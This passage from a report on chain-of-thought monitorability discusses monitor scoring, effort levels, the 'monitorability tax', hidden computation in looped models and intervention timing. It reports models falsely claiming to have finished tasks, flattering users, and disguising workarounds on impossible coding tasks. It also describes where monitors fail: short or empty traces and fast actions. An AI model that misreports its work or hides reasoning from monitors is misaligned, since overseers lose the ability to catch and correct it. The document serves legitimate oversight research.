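Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model may pick the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. Suppose the hint points to D, and the model picks D in 25 percent of runs without the hint and 85 percent with it. The hint accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71 percent of the hinted runs that end in D. A monitor that reports the hint's influence in at least 71 percent of these runs gets full marks for true positives, and one that reports it in 35 percent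 gets half marks. This rule is lenient. If the model follows the hint 80 percent of the time and otherwise guesses, the hint is responsible for 94 percent of the D answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still get full marks.

### Monitoring at low and high effort

Guan and colleagues ran o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking at several effort levels and used GPT-5 Thinking at high effort as the monitor. Higher effort produced longer traces, and the monitor's score tended to rise with their length. Because the researchers set the effort level themselves, the result suggests that an operator can make a model easier to monitor by raising its effort. A company that lowers the default effort level to shorten waits, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, could unintentionally make its product harder to monitor.

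The researchers also varied what the monitor could read. Monitors did moderately well at best when they could read only the model's actions (its tool calls, their results and the final answer). They did much better at every effort level with only the trace, and generally did best with the whole record. Guan and colleagues call monitorability "generally quite low" when the monitor sees only actions or short traces.

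More thinking by the model helps a monitor less when the model can misbehave without thinking about it. In one test, every tool the model needs is broken or missing, and the model can falsely claim to have finished the task. Some of these lies left no evidence in the trace. Monitors also did badly on Scruples, a test in which a model judges who is in the wrong in a personal story and may side with the user to please them.

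OpenAI tested its own models with its own monitors. Its models tended to score higher than the three outside models in the comparison (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model). Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor may better understand traces from a related model. The score can be used with any monitor, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) applies it with Alibaba's open Qwen models.

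*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a different measure. A language model rates whether a person could follow the trace and whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Traces from several leading models scored highly on both. This measure needs no examples of misconduct, but a trace could do well on both ratings and still omit what influenced the model.

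### The monitorability tax

A larger model does more arithmetic in each forward pass, so it may need to write down less of its reasoning. To study this, Guan and colleagues trained models of increasing size, with a hundredfold range of pre-training computation. They then trained every model with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, ran each at many effort levels, and compared models with equal scores on science, mathematics and programming tests.

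OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a small model at higher effort could usually replace a large model at low effort. The small model was much easier to monitor and almost as capable, but it used more computation in total. The paper uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation and the slight loss of capability.

A hypothetical model with 30 billion active parameters needs about 60 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens. If a model with 10 billion parameters needs 6,000 tokens to do as well, it uses 120 trillion operations, twice as many. Waiting time, which OpenAI's comparison leaves out, also changes. At 80 tokens per second, the large model takes 12.5 seconds. The small model has a third as many parameters to read from memory, so it might run at 240 tokens per second and take 25 seconds.

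The size of the tax is uncertain because Guan and colleagues trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend well. The trade-off could also differ on tasks unlike those in training.

Training models to be concise could raise the monitorability tax. Guan and colleagues warn that length penalties encourage a model to compress its reasoning or leave out anything it doesn't need for the answer. DeepSeek and Reflection both include such penalties in their methods for teaching effort levels. During two large OpenAI training runs, monitorability largely followed the number of thinking tokens, rising early and then mostly holding steady, apart from a marked dip midway through one run.

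### Giving the monitor more computation

An operator can also let the monitor think for longer. In OpenAI's tests, larger monitors generally did better, and reasoning models were better monitors at higher effort levels. In a comparison on o4-mini, extra effort helped the monitor more when it could read the trace than when it saw only actions. More thinking by the monitor therefore only partly makes up for less thinking by the model, because the monitor still needs evidence to examine.

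Monitoring everything takes a lot of compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives an idea of how much. The amount also varies with how much the model thinks, since a response of 8,200 tokens gives the monitor 41 times as much to read as one of 200 tokens.

Another method is to question the model afterwards. Guan and colleagues kept the original trace and answer in the prompt and asked, for example, whether the model had used the hint or done something "sketchy". The monitor then read the new trace the model wrote while answering. This improved monitorability, especially at low effort, and repeating the question improved it further. The replies alone helped less than the new traces, because models revealed more while reasoning than they told the user. An operator could therefore run most requests at low effort and request more thinking only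 when something looked suspicious, although an agent may already have acted by then.

### Results from 2026

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of their tests and said that OpenAI would report monitorability in future system cards. They also corrected a flaw in the intervention tests, which run each question 30 times with a hint and 30 times without. Even if the hint has no effect, the hinted answer will be more common with it about half the time by chance. Before the correction, the monitor lost points in those cases for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist.

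The corrected method uses 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to check that the effect is clearly larger than chance, and the other 12 to calculate the score. The correction showed that an apparent fall in monitorability during one training run was noise, because the model had almost stopped doing what the monitor was supposed to detect.

In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi considered its monitorability mostly similar to that of past models. A clearer change came with GPT-6 Astra in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's traces were less informative to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, though the gap narrowed for longer traces. Most of the difference came from Astra writing shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, that left out or weakened the evidence. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored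 lower on almost every test. A customer who switched from Sol to Astra at medium effort would therefore get a model that is harder to monitor.

Trace length doesn't fully explain why one model is easier to monitor than another. In one test, the prompt included a patient's own guess at the diagnosis. The guess influenced Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces appeared independent of it. Sol was still easier to monitor in this test when the traces were equally long. In the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol more openly described its own as a way around the restriction.

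Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. On two tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them. On two others, OpenAI attributes the difference to the monitor misjudging Sol. Monitors with the whole record still did worse with Astra at most lengths.

A model that is harder to monitor doesn't necessarily behave worse. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model, and its monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra's lower count is good evidence of better conduct only if the monitor works about equally well on both models. If it caught 80 percent of serious cases with Sol but only 40 percent with Astra, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, ignoring false alarms. These percentages are hypothetical, because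 OpenAI doesn't report catch rates for these tasks, but they show why a drop in flags is harder to interpret when monitorability also falls.

### Computation that leaves no text

When a model skips thinking, as Anthropic says Claude may do on simple requests at medium or low effort, a monitor can see only the model's actions and answer. OpenAI judges that many highly destructive actions would still be obvious, but that subtle misconduct can be hard to tell from an honest mistake. For instance, a badly run experiment looks the same whether the model botched it on purpose or by accident.

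When a company shares only summaries of a model's traces, customers and outside researchers can't check how much of the evidence the summaries keep, though the company can still monitor the full text. Guan and colleagues left Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models out of their comparison because the companies share only summaries.

Models can also do more without writing out their reasoning than they used to. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning before it answered, Astra completed a much wider range of tasks than earlier models. These included tasks that require an immediate number, which leave no room for working in a tool call or the final answer. OpenAI also cites results from the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that Astra's time horizon without a trace may have grown about tenfold. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured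 by how long a person would need. OpenAI has no current plans to sell a setting without reasoning, but Astra sometimes writes an empty trace anyway.

Looped models add computation that never appears as text. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses this method, which Fortune calls recurrent depth, and that safety researchers worried it would make the model harder to monitor. Raschka replied that repeating layers doesn't by itself suppress a trace. It may let a model write fewer intermediate steps, but so does making the model larger. The system card reports that Astra writes shorter traces, which is consistent with this account but doesn't show whether looping is the cause.

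The amount of hidden computation matters more than whether a model loops. Researchers call the longest chain of dependent steps that a model can carry out without writing anything down its opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* sets out a way to calculate it, so that companies could disclose it for their models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra's depth isn't much greater than GPT-4's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*

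The number of layers gives a rough limit on the length of a chain of hidden steps. In an ordinary transformer, the chain can't pass through more layers than the model has, even over a long response, because attention at each layer uses only what the layer below produced for earlier tokens. If a model runs a 24-layer core four times, the limit is 96 layers.

Some ways of saving memory raise the maximum depth much further. When Ouro keeps only the attention entries from the last loop, the first loop on a new token can read results from the last loop on the previous token, so each further token can add up to 72 layers. Over ten tokens, the maximum is 96 + 9 × 72 = 744 layers instead of 96. A company that discloses depth should therefore state whether the figure covers one token or a whole response. Even then, depth measures how much a model could compute without writing, not how much it does,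 so tests with reasoning turned off are still necessary.

### Serving speed and the time to intervene

Even a monitor that recognizes misconduct needs time to raise an alarm, and somebody or something must then stop the model. The number of tokens a model writes in the meantime is

serving speed × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

OpenAI said in November 2026 that it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system, which covers research work such as training and evaluation and also halts output if the control system itself fails. The 35 seconds start when OpenAI decides to intervene. In September, The Next Web (2026) reported that staff who receive an alert pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The table shows how much a single stream of text could grow in each period.

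| Serving speed | Written in 35 seconds | Written in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second | 3,500 | 180,000 |
| 250 tokens per second | 8,750 | 450,000 |
| 750 tokens per second | 26,250 | 1,350,000 |

The last row uses the top speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast service for customers. The 35-second figure may not apply to that service. Agents would also usually write less than this because they spend much of their time waiting for tools. But a job may run many agents at once, and a thousand of them at 100 tokens per second could write 3.5 million tokens in 35 seconds.

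Human review takes up far more of this time than the technical stop. If the decision took 30 minutes, cutting the stop from 35 seconds to 5 would save little time. Pausing automatically on the most serious alerts would save much more, but false alarms would then interrupt legitimate work.

The amount of text also matters less than what the model does with it. A command to delete a folder may take only 20 tokens, which a model running at 100 tokens per second writes in a fifth of a second. A stop order would arrive too late to prevent the deletion, so the operator would have to hold risky commands until a monitor approves them, which makes the agent slower.

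A long trace can give the operator time to act. Suppose an agent states a harmful plan at the start of a 5,000-token trace, a monitor reading along raises the alarm at once, and the operator immediately sends a stop order that takes 35 seconds to arrive. At 100 tokens per second, the agent acts after 50 seconds, so the order arrives in time. At 250 tokens per second, the agent acts after 20 seconds, and the order arrives too late. With a 100-token trace, the order is too late at either speed. Lower effort and faster serving therefore both reduce the time available to intervene.

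### Token counts as a warning sign

Token counts are easy to record, and customers can often see them even when they can't read the trace. But an unusual count on a single run is probably a weak sign of misconduct. Agents can use many times more tokens on one run of a task than on another for harmless reasons, and misconduct doesn't have to use many tokens.

Monitoring is also harder because serious misconduct is rare. Suppose an operator flagged the longest 1 percent of the 54,218 runs in OpenAI's simulation of Astra (542 runs), and that these included half of the 34 runs with serious flags, which is a generous assumption. Staff would find 17 real cases in 542 alarms, or about 3 percent, and miss the other 17. This alarm would score 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.50, twice as high as guessing, even though nearly all of its warnings would be false.

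Time is a worse indicator than token count, because a slow response may only mean the server was busy. Both need a baseline for the same model, effort level and kind of task. An operator who moved from Sol to Astra without resetting the baseline could get short-trace alarms on a large share of ordinary requests.

Counts are more useful for showing when another monitor has little text to examine. If a trace is nearly empty, finding nothing wrong in it provides almost no reassurance. The operator could then check the actions more closely, ask follow-up questions, or run the request again at higher effort before allowing a risky step. An unusually long trace is a reason to check the answer, but it isn't evidence of bad intent.

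Averages over many requests can also reveal changes that single counts can't. In the earlier lognormal example, the standard deviation of trace length was 131 percent of the mean. The average over 10,000 independent requests would vary by only about 1.3 percent, so a 10 percent shift would stand out. Such a shift could come from a new default, a recalibrated effort level, a change in what users ask, or inputs designed to waste computation. The operator could tell from the average that something had changed, but would still have to read some of the requests and traces to find out what.
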